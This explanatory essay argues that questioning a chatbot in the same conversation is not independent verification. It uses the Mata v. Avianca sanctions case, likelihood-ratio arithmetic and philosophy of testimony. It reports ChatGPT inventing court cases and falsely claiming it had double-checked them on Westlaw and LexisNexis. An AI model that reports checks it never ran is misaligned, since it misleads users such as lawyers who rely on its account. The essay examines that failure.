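# Why questioning an AI model within a conversation is not independent verification

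## How a chatbot answers a question about its own answer

A chatbot such as ChatGPT answers questions by running a language model, a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text how to produce more text. Its answers are often right and sometimes invented, and the two read much the same. So people ask the chatbot "Are you sure?" or "Is that source real?" and treat the reply as a check on the first answer, as they might with a colleague. These questions can turn up useful evidence, but they are not independent verification, which is a check whose result depends on the facts by some route other than the answer being tested. The difference is easy to miss because a reply that only restates the first answer can be more persuasive than the original.

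The *claim* is the statement in the model's first answer that the user wants to check. The *transcript* is the text of the conversation so far, and a *follow-up* is any later question or challenge in the same conversation. A model *holds* if it keeps its first answer after a follow-up and *flips* if it changes that answer.

### Mata v. Avianca

The best-known example comes from a federal court in New York in 2023. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca over a serving cart that struck his knee on a flight. Avianca replied that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted cases holding that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline. His firm's legal database gave him little access to federal decisions, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he took for a kind of search engine.

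In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, Judge P. Kevin Castel reconstructed what happened next from the chat history. Schwartz first told ChatGPT to "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled by bankruptcy" ("tolled" means paused). His later prompts included "provide case law" and "show me more cases". ChatGPT produced names, citations and quotations for decisions that did not exist. One was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a 2019 ruling of the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. Schwartz cited several of them in a brief, which a colleague signed and filed on 1 March.

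At some point he also questioned ChatGPT about its work, and he later gave the court screenshots. According to the transcription on the legal-news site Mondaq, he asked whether *Varghese* was a real case, and ChatGPT said yes and repeated the citation. When he asked for its source, ChatGPT apologized for earlier confusion and said that "upon double-checking" it had found that the case "does indeed exist" on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two large commercial databases of American law. He then asked whether the other cases were fake, and ChatGPT said they were real too.

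The clerk of the Eleventh Circuit reported that no party named Varghese had appeared there since electronic filing began in 2010. The docket number and the page cited in the Federal Reporter, the printed series of appeals court decisions, belonged to other cases. Castel imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 on Schwartz, his colleague and their firm, and ordered them to write to their client and to each judge named as an author of the fake opinions.

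The record does not settle whether Schwartz questioned ChatGPT and believed its reply before filing, as the story is usually told, or asked only afterwards. His *Affidavit* (2023), from May, stated that ChatGPT had "assured the reliability" of its content, which suggests that he asked before filing. In his June declaration, which the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy reprinted in *Lawyer Explains How He Used ChatGPT to Produce Filing*, he wrote that he asked after the court's order of 4 May, when he already suspected that *Varghese* was fake, and that the reply confirmed his suspicion. The reply may therefore have misled nobody. Castel found the two accounts contradictory and counted them toward his finding of bad faith.

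A different follow-up, Schwartz's request for copies of the cases, did cause harm. The court had ordered the copies after Avianca's lawyers could not find the cases. ChatGPT generated excerpts with captions, judges' names, docket numbers and citations to more nonexistent decisions, and these were filed as exhibits on 25 April. Schwartz later said that such details were why he could not imagine that the cases were invented. He had also searched outside the conversation for the full text of *Varghese* and failed to find it. That search was a real check, unlike the excerpts, but he discounted it because he thought the case might be unpublished or hard to get.

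Those pages contained evidence that the case was not genuine. Castel noted that *Varghese* begins as a wrongful-death claim over George Scaria Varghese and turns into a complaint by Anish Varghese about an overbooked flight. Anyone who read the opening passages could have noticed this. The lawyers' request for more text had given them material to check, but they did not examine it.

In January 2025 a South African judge, Elsje-Marié Bezuidenhout, ruled on an application by a politician, Philani Mavundla, whose lawyers had cited nine cases. According to Moonstone's *AI in legal research under scrutiny after fake case citations* (2025), court researchers could find only two of them. The trainee who drafted the document denied using AI. The judge then entered into ChatGPT the citation of a case that she already knew was missing from the law reports. ChatGPT replied that the case existed and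 concerned the powers of the Public Protector, an official who investigates government misconduct. When she asked whether it also dealt with the legal point for which the lawyers had cited it, ChatGPT said it did. Unlike Schwartz, she knew the right answer before she asked, so she could tell that both replies were wrong. She ordered the firm to pay for two extra court appearances and referred the matter to the profession's regulator.

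Inventions of this sort still reach courts in large numbers. Vaquill (2026), a vendor's blog, reported that the lawyer Damien Charlotin's public database of such decisions listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026. The count includes cases of invented material whether or not a lawyer had asked a chatbot to confirm it.

### From the question to the reply

When a user sends a follow-up question, the product joins the company's standing instructions, the transcript and the new question into one text. It then splits that text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives them to the model as input. The model computes nothing between replies, so it has not thought any further about the matter in the meantime.

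The model then calculates a score, z, for every token in its vocabulary, as a candidate for the next piece of text. The calculation runs through the model's weights, the many billions of numbers that training adjusted and that ordinarily stay fixed for the whole conversation. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the most likely tokens dominate. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, a step called *sampling*. It adds the token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The reply ends when the software draws a special end marker.

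Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the reply to "Is Varghese a real case?" begins with "Yes" with probability 0.7, with "I" (as in "I could not find it") with probability 0.2, and with "No" with probability 0.1. At T = 1, three users in ten get a reply that doesn't begin with "Yes". At T = 0.5, the formula in effect squares the three probabilities and rescales them to sum to one, which raises the probability of "Yes" to about 0.91. The first token affects the rest of the reply, so after "Yes" the model is likely to restate the citation and unlikely to retract it.

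The software developer Simon Willison (2023) describes this variation with *Varghese* itself in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*. When he asked ChatGPT 3.5 for a complete summary of the case in May 2023, the same prompt sometimes produced a realistic fake and sometimes an apology that it could find no information. A user who asks once sees only one possible reply and can't tell from it what the others would have been.

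A reply's value as evidence depends on where its information comes from. A model without tools can draw only on what its weights retain from training and on what the user and the model have already written in the conversation. When the claim is false, both sources are unreliable. The same weights produced the false claim, and the transcript now contains it, complete with volume and page number, as something the model has already asserted. The model does not look up the citation in the Federal Reporter at any step.

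The second reply can still differ from the first for good reasons. "Give me a case that supports this" and "Does this case exist?" are different inputs, and a model may invent an answer to the first even if its weights contain enough information to answer the second correctly. Some of Willison's attempts produced the warning that Schwartz never got. But the same model may give such a warning on one attempt and not on another, so the absence of a warning does not mean that the model looked for the case and found it.

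Willison guessed that chatbots' replies mention double-checking because the training data contains many dialogues in which one person asks "are you sure?" and another answers that they checked, and the model continues the same pattern. This is probably only part of the explanation, since companies also train chatbots further on examples and ratings of good replies. Either way, a model can produce a reply that mentions double-checking without having checked anything.

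### What carries over from the first answer

The model that writes the second reply has some of what was present at the first, and how much depends on the product.

| Present at the first answer | At the follow-up |
|---|---|
| The words of the answer | In the transcript, unless a long conversation forces the product to cut or summarise it |
| The weights | The same, unless the product switches to another model |
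| Hidden reasoning (text that some models write before the visible answer) | Some products keep it in the input; others drop it |
| Tool results, such as pages from a web search | Some products keep them in full; others shorten or remove them |
| Memory (notes that a product saves from one conversation to the next) | Usually in the input again, perhaps with changes |
| The probabilities of the tokens that the draw passed over | Not in the transcript |

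The last row matters because a transcript does not show how likely the model was to give a different answer. The transcript is the same whether the model produced the name "Varghese" with probability 0.9 or 0.05.

To write the new reply, the model processes the words of the first answer again, or the software reuses intermediate values that it stored the first time. Some of what went into the choice of each word can therefore still influence the new reply, but nothing in the sampling process guarantees that the reply reports it accurately. If the product has dropped the hidden reasoning, the model is also working from a different text than the one that led to the answer. When a user asks "Why did you write that?", the model thus generates new text about an earlier computation, and it may have only part of the information it needs to describe that computation correctly.

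### What a user may want from a follow-up

Sometimes the user wants the model to clarify its answer, such as which court it meant or whether "tolled" means paused or cancelled. The model can usually do this from the transcript, because the user is asking it to state the claim more clearly, not yet to give a reason to believe it.

When a user asks for more evidence, the reply should change their confidence in the claim if that reply is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false, or vice versa. Schwartz was asking for evidence when he requested the full opinions, and the request might have been a fairly good one if he had checked the docket numbers against the court's own records, as Avianca's lawyers did.

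A check is independent verification only if its result depends on whether the claim is true, regardless of the model's first answer. The clerk's search of the Eleventh Circuit's filing system meets that standard because it would have given the same result if ChatGPT had never produced the word "Varghese". When asked to verify the case with the question "Is Varghese a real case?", ChatGPT repeated the claim and included the citation.

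Follow-up questions also differ in whether they are about the world or about the model. A law library can settle whether *Varghese* exists, but not whether ChatGPT made the case up, checked it, or was confident in it. The sentence that began "Upon double-checking" contained a claim of each kind, that the case existed and that ChatGPT had checked. Both were false, but one such claim can be true when the other is false. A chatbot might run a search and misread the result, or affirm a real case without having looked.

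"What is your source?" can mean either "What document supports this claim?" or "What did you draw on when you wrote it?" A model can name an excellent source that played no part in its answer. A user who only wants to know whether the claim is true can read that source to check, but it won't show how the model arrived at the claim.

### When the chatbot can look things up

Current chatbot products can search the web and run code during a conversation, so Willison's 2023 statement that ChatGPT could not double-check no longer describes chatbots. The model writes a request in a set format, and the product's software runs the search or code and adds the result to the transcript. The model then continues from the longer text.

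This gives the facts another way in. A follow-up about a doubtful case can now set off a search of court records, and the reply may rest on a page that would have read the same whatever the model had written earlier. "Within the dialogue" therefore does not always mean "without outside information". (*Varghese* itself has become too easy a test. A search for it turns up pages about the scandal, and newer models have probably met the story in training.)

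The model's own output normally determines whether a search happens, what to search for, and how the reply interprets the results. "I double-checked" may now be a true report, or it may be the same stock phrase as in 2023 with no search behind it, and the user can't tell which from the wording. Many products list the searches they ran and link to the pages, so the user can often find out. A tool result starts to serve as a check when the user opens the link, because the user is then no longer relying on the model's account of the page.

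## When a second answer adds evidence

The case against counting a follow-up reply as a check has three premises:

1. A reply independently verifies a claim only if it depends on the truth by a route other than the first answer.
2. A follow-up reply comes from the same weights as the first answer, and from a transcript that contains that answer.
3. The reply therefore shares the first answer's main sources of error.

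If all three are true, a follow-up reply does not independently verify the claim, however confident its wording. It may still be weak evidence, because two answers can share their main sources of error without sharing all of them.

The premise about routes defines "independent verification", so no experiment could refute it, though someone might propose a better definition. The premise about weights and transcript is a fact about how chatbots run, and it has exceptions, such as a product that switches models partway or adds search results to the transcript. Inferring shared error from that premise requires data, because two answers with the same origin can contain different mistakes, just as an accountant who adds up a column twice does not always make the same mistake. Only measurement can show how often a model's second reply repeats the mistake in its first, and the rate may vary with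 the model, the subject and the wording of the question.

A second answer can add evidence because it may use knowledge or computation that the first did not. Asking a model whether a case exists can bring out knowledge that asking for a supporting case did not. A model that gave a figure without working it out can write out the working when asked, so the second figure comes from a calculation it did not do the first time. Spotting a mistake is also often easier than avoiding it.

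As this objection shows, follow-up questions can be useful, but a user cannot tell from the wording of a second reply whether it added evidence. If the model learned something wrong, say because training conflated two cases with similar names, more computation with the same weights may start from the same error. A user needs a way to judge how much evidence a given reply adds, since it could add some or repeat the error.

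### How far a reply should move a reader

The *likelihood ratio* of a reply is the probability of getting that reply if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 should leave the reader's confidence where it was. Ratios above 1 should raise it, and ratios below 1 should lower it. The calculation is easiest with odds, which are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

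odds after the reply = odds before the reply × likelihood ratio

Suppose a chatbot has cited a court decision, and the reader thinks there is a 0.70 probability that the decision is real. The odds are 0.70/0.30, or about 2.33. The reader asks whether the decision is real, and the chatbot says yes. If, to use illustrative rates, the chatbot says yes for 95% of the real citations it has given and 90% of those it has invented, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. This raises the odds to 2.46 and the probability to 0.71.

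Suppose the reader searches a legal database instead. It returns a match for 98% of real citations and 2% of invented ones, so a match has a likelihood ratio of 49 and raises the probability that the citation is real to 0.99.

| Result | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the citation is real |
|---|---|---|
| No check yet | – | 0.70 |
| Model says yes | 1.06 | 0.71 |
| Model says no | 0.50 | 0.54 |
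| Database has a match | 49 | 0.99 |
| Database has no match | 0.02 | 0.05 |

In this example, the model's "yes" is almost no evidence that a citation is real, because the model confirms almost everything it made up as well as 95% of real citations. It would take 72 confirmations of this strength to equal one match in the database, even assuming that each "yes" is independent of the others given whether the citation is real. That assumption is unlikely to hold for replies in a single conversation.

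A "no" from the same model is stronger evidence than a "yes". It halves the odds that the citation is real, because the model rejects invented citations twice as often as real ones. If a model retracted true and false answers equally often whenever a user sounded doubtful, its "no" would provide no evidence either.

The relevant rates are also those for citations that this model has already produced, with its own answer in the transcript. A model might reject most of the fake citations that someone else types in and still confirm most of the ones it invented, since it generated those to fit the request. A high score on a general test of spotting fakes would therefore not show how much evidence the follow-up answer adds.

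### A second believer who adds nothing

The mathematics of this problem comes from the study of testimony between people. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson should weigh agreement among experts. He imagined a guru whose disciples believe whatever the guru believes. Each disciple is therefore exactly as reliable as the guru, but someone who has already heard the guru learns nothing more about the subject by asking the disciples.

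To prove it, let H be the claim, let X stand for the first person's believing H, and let Y stand for the second person's believing it. The sign ¬H means that H is false, and the bar | means "given". The likelihood ratio for the first person's belief alone is

P(X | H) / P(X | ¬H)

and for both beliefs together it is

P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | ¬H)

By the rules of probability, the second expression is equal to

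[P(X | H) / P(X | ¬H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and ¬H)]

So the second person contributes only the fraction on the right. If that person always agrees with the first, both probabilities in the fraction are 1, so the fraction equals 1 and the agreement adds no evidence.

The proof also applies if the second person agrees with the first only some of the time, say 80% or 40%. As long as that rate is the same whether H is true or false, the numerator and denominator are equal and the fraction is still 1. Goldman calls such a person a *non-discriminating reflector*.

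The same algebra applies to a chatbot if X is its first answer and Y is the "yes" that follows. The fraction on the right is then 0.95/0.90, as in the example above. The model in that example is very nearly a non-discriminating reflector of itself, and it would be a perfect one if it confirmed 90% of its citations whether they were real or invented. A model that abandons one in five of its answers when questioned, regardless of whether they are true, gives no more evidence by standing by an answer than a model that never changes its answers, though users may trust it more after seeing it back down.

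To add evidence, the second person must be more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false:

P(Y | X and H) > P(Y | X and ¬H)

Goldman describes two ways a second person's agreement can add evidence. The second person may reach the belief independently of the first, as with two eyewitnesses or two separate experiments. Or they may rely partly on the first person, listening to their reasons, thinking of objections the first never considered, and agreeing only after finding answers to them. A database lookup is the first kind of check, since it bypasses the chatbot. Defenders of follow-up questions hope for the second kind, in which the chatbot critically reviews its first answer. By the inequality, such a review took place only if the second reply would be less likely to endorse the first answer if it were false than if it were true.

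The philosopher John Pollock suggested a more generous rule, that people may treat two experts as independent until they have a reason not to. Goldman rejected this because people in the same field so often take their views from a common third party. Even under Pollock's rule, a user can't presume that two replies from one model in one conversation are independent, because the user already knows they have a common source.

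Learning how a source works can change how much evidence its testimony provides, even when the testimony stays the same. In another of Goldman's examples, a driver rests in a parked car with closed eyes and hears someone nearby name the make and colour of each passing car. The driver has some reason to believe the descriptions, but loses that reason after looking up and seeing that the speaker is blindfolded. A user who learns that a chatbot ran no search before it wrote "upon double-checking" is in much the same position.

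He is also wary of judging experts by their manner. A quick, smooth answer to an objection may be a sign that the speaker has mastered the subject, but skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses also answer this way. Fluency is an even poorer guide with chatbots because they answer almost every challenge fluently.

### Newspapers and copied exams

In section 265 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein argues that someone cannot confirm his memory of a train's departure time by calling up a mental image of the timetable. He compares the attempt to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true. *Hauptli’s Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein’s Philosophical Investigations* identifies the passage's key sentence as "justification consists in appealing to something independent".

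Wittgenstein was right that a second copy of the same newspaper adds no evidence for the headline. Every copy in the print run carries that headline whether or not the event took place, so the second has a likelihood ratio of 1. If the first copy was smudged or the buyer misread it, though, a second would reveal the mistake, because copies share errors that arose before printing but not those that arose afterwards. Similarly, a second reply from a chatbot might expose an error caused by random token sampling in the first, but give the user little evidence about whether the weights hold the right information.

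Zach Barnett's *Belief Dependence* describes a more debatable case. A student who can't solve a problem in a logic exam peeks at the answers of three classmates, all equally good at logic. Anna has answered "not-p", while Beth and Chad have both answered "p". The two-to-one split favours "p", but then the student remembers seeing Chad copy from Beth, which makes the split seem one to one.

Jennifer Lackey, whose 2013 argument Barnett sets out to answer, objects that whether Chad's answer adds support depends on how he copied Beth's. If he double-checked her answer before taking it, then two people have in effect looked at it, and only one has looked at Anna's. If he only made sure that Beth was good at logic, his copying is still weak evidence that she is reliable. In both cases his belief adds support even though it depends completely on hers, in Lackey's sense. If he copied without checking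 either, he was being irrational, and Lackey thinks that is reason enough to ignore him, without any special rule about dependent beliefs.

Barnett replies that the value of agreement depends on whether an onlooker could have predicted it. Chad's belief is completely dependent on Beth's if someone who knew her answer and how he works could have been certain of his answer. In that case, their two beliefs together provide exactly as much evidence as hers alone. This rule accounts for Lackey's cases and keeps the original intuition. If Chad double-checks but is known never to change a copied answer, his agreement adds nothing. If he would correct half of Beth's mistakes, his agreement was not certain beforehand, so it adds some evidence.

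Suppose Beth is right five times in six, so her answer alone deserves a confidence of about 0.83. If Chad reviews her answers, correcting half her mistakes and never spoiling a right answer, he is twice as likely to agree when she is right as when she is wrong, and his agreement raises confidence to about 0.91. If he had instead worked alone and been as reliable as Beth, their agreement would have raised it to about 0.96, by Barnett's figure. So a real check of someone else's answer can be useful, though it adds less evidence than an independent solution. This is the best case for asking a chatbot to re-check its work, and it depends entirely on how many of its own errors the model would catch and how many right answers it would spoil.

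When Chad only vets Beth, an onlooker learns something from seeing him copy her answer, unless the onlooker already knows that he thinks well of her. As Barnett points out, Chad's good opinion of Beth would count for just as much if he fell ill and missed the exam.

This kind of dependence does not require contact. Barnett imagines millions of people judging the sex of a chicken by the same method, which is right 90% of the time and which nobody misapplies. Even if they discovered the method separately and never met, an onlooker who knows how they work should be 90% confident in their unanimous verdict, the same as if only one of them had spoken. Similarly, two replies from one model could share a method and its mistakes even without the transcript, so the transcript may not be the whole problem.

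Agreement can be uninformative even when the second answer is unpredictable. In another of the paper's cases, Chad rolls a die before each question, copies Beth's answer on one to five, and writes the opposite on a six. Nobody can be sure what he will write, and he is right more often than wrong. His answer is still worthless to anyone who has seen Beth's, because it adds only the result of the roll. A chatbot is much like Chad, because its replies also depend partly on random draws. When the draws alone decide whether it keeps or changes its answer, the user learns nothing about the claim from either outcome.

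Agreement can be stronger evidence than it would be from fully independent sources. If Beth is weak where Chad is strong and the reverse, they will rarely settle on the same wrong answer, so their agreement justifies a confidence above 0.96. For the same reason, a second method is very useful if it fails on different problems from the first. Calculating a figure with computer code might fail on different problems from recalling it from training, but recalling it a second time probably would not.

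Barnett adds that independence should be assessed for each opinion, not for the person who holds it. In his example, Chad copies Beth's answer when she marks it as one of her surest, and otherwise works the problem himself. His answers are therefore independent of hers on some questions but not on others. Asking whether chatbots in general give independent replies is similarly unhelpful, because the same model can give a one-word confirmation and a fresh derivation a minute apart.

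### Good judges of other people's knowledge

In *When experts disagree* (2007), David Coady argues that the principle behind the proof is not true in general, and that the formal argument rests on an "illegitimate assumption". As Alves and Posselt explain in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, the proof assumes that a follower's agreement leaves the listener's probability for the claim unchanged, but a follower may know whom to follow. For example, people who repeat a meteorologist's forecast may know which meteorologists have been right before, without knowing anything about weather. Coady calls this *meta-expertise*, and thinks it gives a listener more reason to believe the forecast.

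An example with invented figures shows that he has a point. A listener thinks a speaker is equally likely to be a good source, who is right 90% of the time, or a useless one, who is right 50% of the time. If the listener has no prior view on the claim, they should be 0.70 confident in it once the speaker has asserted it. A follower who knows nothing about the subject then repeats the assertion. This follower repeats 80% of what good sources say but only 20% of what useless ones say. The repetition therefore makes it more likely that the speaker is a good source, so the listener's confidence in the claim should rise to 0.82.

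The algebra still holds, however. Because good sources are right more often, this follower is also more likely, from the listener's point of view, to repeat a true assertion (59%) than a false one (30%). That satisfies the inequality for adding evidence, so the follower is not a non-discriminating reflector in the sense the proof requires. Coady's argument is better read as a warning against calling people reflectors merely because they defer. Similarly, a chatbot that keeps its first answer more often on subjects where its first answers are dependable could add evidence by doing so, even if it had nothing new to say about the claim.

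Whether that is likely depends on how the filtering works. Andrew Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's later book *What to Believe Now*, finds the argument persuasive for climate scientists, who can tell good work in their field from bad, but does not accept Coady's extension of it to rumours. Coady reasons that people tend not to pass on what strikes them as implausible, so a rumour usually becomes more credible as it spreads. Alexandra answers that what strikes people as plausible may have little to do with the evidence. The medieval libel that Jews murdered Christian children, for example, spread among people whose other false beliefs made it seem likely. Workplace rumours do tend to be accurate, but there the hearers have a stake in the truth, some hold relevant information, and they know which colleagues to trust.

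A chatbot judging a citation it invented seems closer to the person who believes a rumour. The model generated the citation to fit, with a suitable court, a likely date and a volume number in the right format, so a second judgment based on those features will tend to accept it.

### Agreement among witnesses with no credibility

A second answer reached separately adds evidence only if the way it was reached has some connection with the truth. A coin toss is independent of anything a chatbot has written, but it is useless as a check. *The Value of Independence between Experts* (Jack Wright, 2024) makes the general point in criticising Finnur Dellsén's proof that agreement is a better guide to truth when experts form their views more autonomously. The proof compares a more and a less autonomous group and assumes that both are equally likely to agree on a hypothesis when it is true. Wright shows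 that the conclusion reverses if they are instead equally likely to agree on it when it is false. Statistical independence does not make a group reliable, and Wright likens ten identical experts deciding separately to checking the same evidence ten times.

Philosophers have argued since 1946 about how credible each source must be before their agreement counts as evidence. That year, C. I. Lewis wrote that several rather unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story can make it very probable, provided each has at least a little credibility. Laurence BonJour replied in 1985 that they need none, since enough independent agreement would leave truth-telling as the only available explanation. This mattered to BonJour because he was defending coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together.

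Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* credits Michael Huemer (1997) with the first argument that BonJour was wrong and Erik Olsson (2002) with a more general proof. Let E₁ and E₂ be two witnesses' reports that A is true. The proof has two conditions. The first is that the reports are independent once the truth is fixed:

P(E₂ | E₁ and A) = P(E₂ | A)

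P(E₂ | E₁ and ¬A) = P(E₂ | ¬A)

The other is that neither report has any credibility alone:

P(A | E₁) = P(A) and P(A | E₂) = P(A)

It follows that the two together have none either:

P(A | E₁ and E₂) = P(A)

A report that leaves the probability of A unchanged has a likelihood ratio of 1. The ratios of independent reports multiply, so any number of such reports combined still has a ratio of 1 and leaves the probability unchanged.

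William Roche's *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification* gives an example with ten suspects, each with a probability of 0.1 of being guilty. Twenty witnesses who have not colluded all name Smith. If none of the witnesses has any individual credibility, the probability that Smith did it stays at 0.1. Many people find this hard to accept because it seems unlikely that so many liars would name the same man by chance.

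A witness with no credibility is nine times as likely to be lying as telling the truth, rather than equally likely, because there are nine ways to name the wrong suspect and one way to name the right one. Three such witnesses are therefore 729 times as likely to all be lying as to all be telling the truth. But if Smith is innocent, the chance that three liars all name him is one in 729, so the two figures cancel.

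If each witness were as likely to be honest as lying, one report would raise the probability of Smith's guilt from 0.1 to 0.5, a second would raise it to 0.9, and a third to about 0.99. BonJour had this powerful effect in mind, but the calculation assumes that each witness has some individual credibility. In earlier work, Roche suggested that BonJour used "no credibility" in this weaker sense, to describe a report that leaves the probability of the claim at 0.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy regards that reading as non-standard.

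Hardly anyone disputes the mathematics, but there is still debate over what it applies to. Roche argues that it does not refute coherentism, because coherentists deny only that a belief can be justified without support from other beliefs. They can accept that individual beliefs have some credibility in the statistical sense. By 2011, Huemer had come to think that his original conditions were the wrong ones. He now prefers to define independence by an inequality, P(E₂ | E₁ and A) > P(E₂ | E₁ and ¬A), which has the same form as Goldman's condition for when a second believer adds evidence. Under Huemer's revised conditions, agreement can raise the probability of A but is not guaranteed to.

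Ted Poston (2021), in *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence*, replaces probability with ECHO, a model by the philosopher Paul Thagard that scores sets of statements by how well they explain one another. With one report from an unknown witness, "the witness is truthful" and "the witness is misleading" explain the evidence equally well, and each scores 2. With several agreeing reports, truthfulness scores higher, as BonJour expected. This matches how people reason about witnesses. But the scores don't estimate how often such witnesses are right, which a person deciding whether to rely on a citation needs to know.

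According to *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (2014), another limit of the impossibility results is that they do not apply when testimonies agree on incidental details as well as the main claim. If two strangers both report a robbery, and both mention unprompted that the robber had a green umbrella, their agreement is hard to explain unless they saw the same thing.

Most chatbot answers have some credibility, so the theorem rarely applies to them exactly. It nearly applies where a model's answers hardly vary with the facts, as may happen with minor court decisions that left little trace in its training data. If a user asks the model to confirm such a decision, then to name the judge, then to give a summary, the replies can fit together very well. People are right to be impressed when details from strangers match, because such matches are hard to fake. A model can easily produce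 them within one conversation, since its earlier replies are part of the input for its later ones.

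## What questioning a human witness can test

Follow-up questions are worth asking someone who saw a car crash because a witness usually knows more than they have said. A questioner can ask about the weather, the traffic lights or the colour of the van, and the witness can draw on a memory that existed before the conversation began, not just on their first statement. The prospect of blame also makes a false answer less likely, since friends and colleagues remember who misled them and a court can punish a witness who lies under oath.

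### Speakers who answer for what they say

The LessWrong essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (TsviBT, 2025) argues that human assertions have features that a language model's text lacks. A person who asserts something in public stakes some reputation on it, and other people keep track of whom to believe on subjects such as mathematics or handling emotions. The speaker also opens the assertion to inquiry. Listeners can ask for examples and definitions, ask what the speaker is still unsure about, and trace a claim back to its source. In the essay's example, David wants to ostracise Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. A few questions would show David that Carol and Bob are both relying on Eve, so he has only one source for the accusations.

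TsviBT writes that a sentence from a model, by contrast, is "said by no one, to no one, for no reason". Nobody behind the text is still investigating the matter or noticing contradictions, and nobody is likely to come back with a correction. The essay is mainly a complaint about people who publish a model's text as their own. A reader who questions such a person finds no thinking behind the words. TsviBT thinks this would be just as bad if models had minds, because the text still wouldn't be the publisher's testimony.

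A chatbot user is in a different position, since the chatbot is there to answer. Later replies take account of earlier ones, so a user can cross-examine it much as a lawyer would a person. Unlike a lawyer, the user can also copy the conversation at a chosen point and try a different question on each copy. No copy has any record of what happened in the others, so this is a good way to find out how much the wording of a question affects the reply. It also makes it easy to cheat by practising on copies until one gives the desired answer, deleting the rest, and showing other people only that transcript.

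A commenter on the essay objected that OpenAI's GPT-5-thinking does investigate, since it writes code, corrects itself and looks things up as it works. TsviBT replied that "investigation" in the essay meant the kind that leads to new concepts. Another commenter compared two hypothetical posts. One gives a 2,000-digit number that anyone can verify as a counterexample to the Collatz conjecture (a claim about sequences of whole numbers), and the other collects Vietnam veterans' accounts of human rights abuses. If a model turned out to have written both, the number would be as valuable as before, but the accounts would be worthless. A speaker's memory and honesty matter when the hearer has to take the speaker's word. Readers can look up a chatbot's citation, but they have to take its word when it says "I double-checked", unless the product displays a record of its searches.

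Philosophers have mostly held that only people can testify. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, finds three assumptions behind this view. A testifier must intend to testify, must be open to judgement as a rational and responsible agent, and must be something that people can trust in the full sense, meaning that it could betray them and not merely let them down as a bridge might. He accepts that chatbots fail on all three counts. But people plainly do form beliefs from what chatbots write, so he proposes an intermediate notion, *AI-testimony*. On his definition, a person gains knowledge of a proposition p by AI-testimony if:

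1. the chatbot's output states p, or the person can infer p from it;
2. an AI generated the output and an algorithm delivered it, with no other human directly involved;
3. the person experiences the output much as they would experience a human's testimony that p;
4. p is true.

The definition classifies knowledge that a person already has, but they can't use it to find out whether they have it. When ChatGPT described *Varghese*, Schwartz's situation met every condition except the truth of p, and he needed the court's records to learn that p was false. The condition about experience doesn't help either, because a fluent false answer also feels like testimony.

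Freiman would hold the people and institutions behind a chatbot responsible for the truth of its output, though he leaves open how to divide the blame among them. This accountability may lead a company to train more accurate models, but it gives a user little reason to believe the second reply more than the first, since the same company is responsible for both.

None of this makes chatbots unreliable. Freiman notes that the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker calls recorded station announcements "fake testimony" but still thinks passengers can learn train times from them.

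### Does cross-examination bring out the truth?

The American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore called cross-examination, in which a lawyer questions the other side's witness, the "greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". Psychologists can test this claim in experiments because they know what the witness saw.

Valentine and Maras (2011), in *The effect of cross-examination on the accuracy of adult eyewitness testimony*, showed 22 students a video of a staged theft. Some watched alone. Others watched in pairs and then discussed it, unaware that their partners had seen a slightly different version, and these students recalled the theft less accurately. About four weeks later, a trainee barrister cross-examined everyone, knowing that changed answers on four points would help the client's case. Sixteen of the 22 (73%) changed at least one, and accuracy fell by 26%. The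 students changed right answers as well as wrong ones. After the cross-examination the two groups were equally accurate, so anyone who heard only that questioning could not have noticed the earlier difference between them.

That experiment was small, and the questioner wanted the answers to change. *Trauma memories on trial* describes a similar result. Suggestive cross-examination about a film led people to change their answers, whether or not earlier misleading questions had distorted their memories.

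In their first experiment, psychologists at the University of Warwick showed 151 people a series of pictures in which a woman steals things from a university department, then asked them 20 yes-or-no questions about it. Three to five days later they asked the questions again, with most of them reworded in a lawyer's style. Leading questions did little harm to accuracy, but questions with negatives did more, such as one asking whether it was "not right" that some lockers were "not blue". Witnesses who added a description in their own words were much more accurate, so some of those who answered wrongly probably remembered the lockers but were confused by the wording.

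These witnesses changed 53% of their wrong answers and 32% of their right ones, so a change was some evidence that the original answer was wrong. But most of their first answers had been right, and they changed 724 right answers to wrong ones while correcting only 369 wrong ones. A lawyer who treated each change as an exposed error would therefore have been wrong about two times in three. Keeping an answer had a likelihood ratio of about 1.45 (0.68 divided by 0.47), which raises the probability that the answer was right from 0.77 to 0.83.

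Witnesses were more likely to change answers they had been unsure of. Those who had been more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones were more likely to become more accurate under questioning. Being made to reconsider helps witnesses when the answers they doubt are wrong, but those with misplaced doubts do worse.

Young children change their answers more easily. *The Effects of Cross-Examination on Children's Reports* (Coburn, 2020) describes an experiment in which Zajac and Hayne took five- and six-year-olds to a police station, where the children had their photographs and fingerprints taken. An interviewer later misled half of them about things that had not happened there, such as trying on handcuffs. Eight months after the children had given their evidence, a new interviewer cross-examined them about four activities. Near the end of the questions on each activity, the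 interviewer asked "are you sure", then expressed disbelief and gave a reason for it, such as that someone had told the child what to say. 85% of the children changed at least one of their four answers, and a third changed all four. The misled children were as likely to abandon a right answer as a wrong one, so for them a change had a likelihood ratio of about 1.

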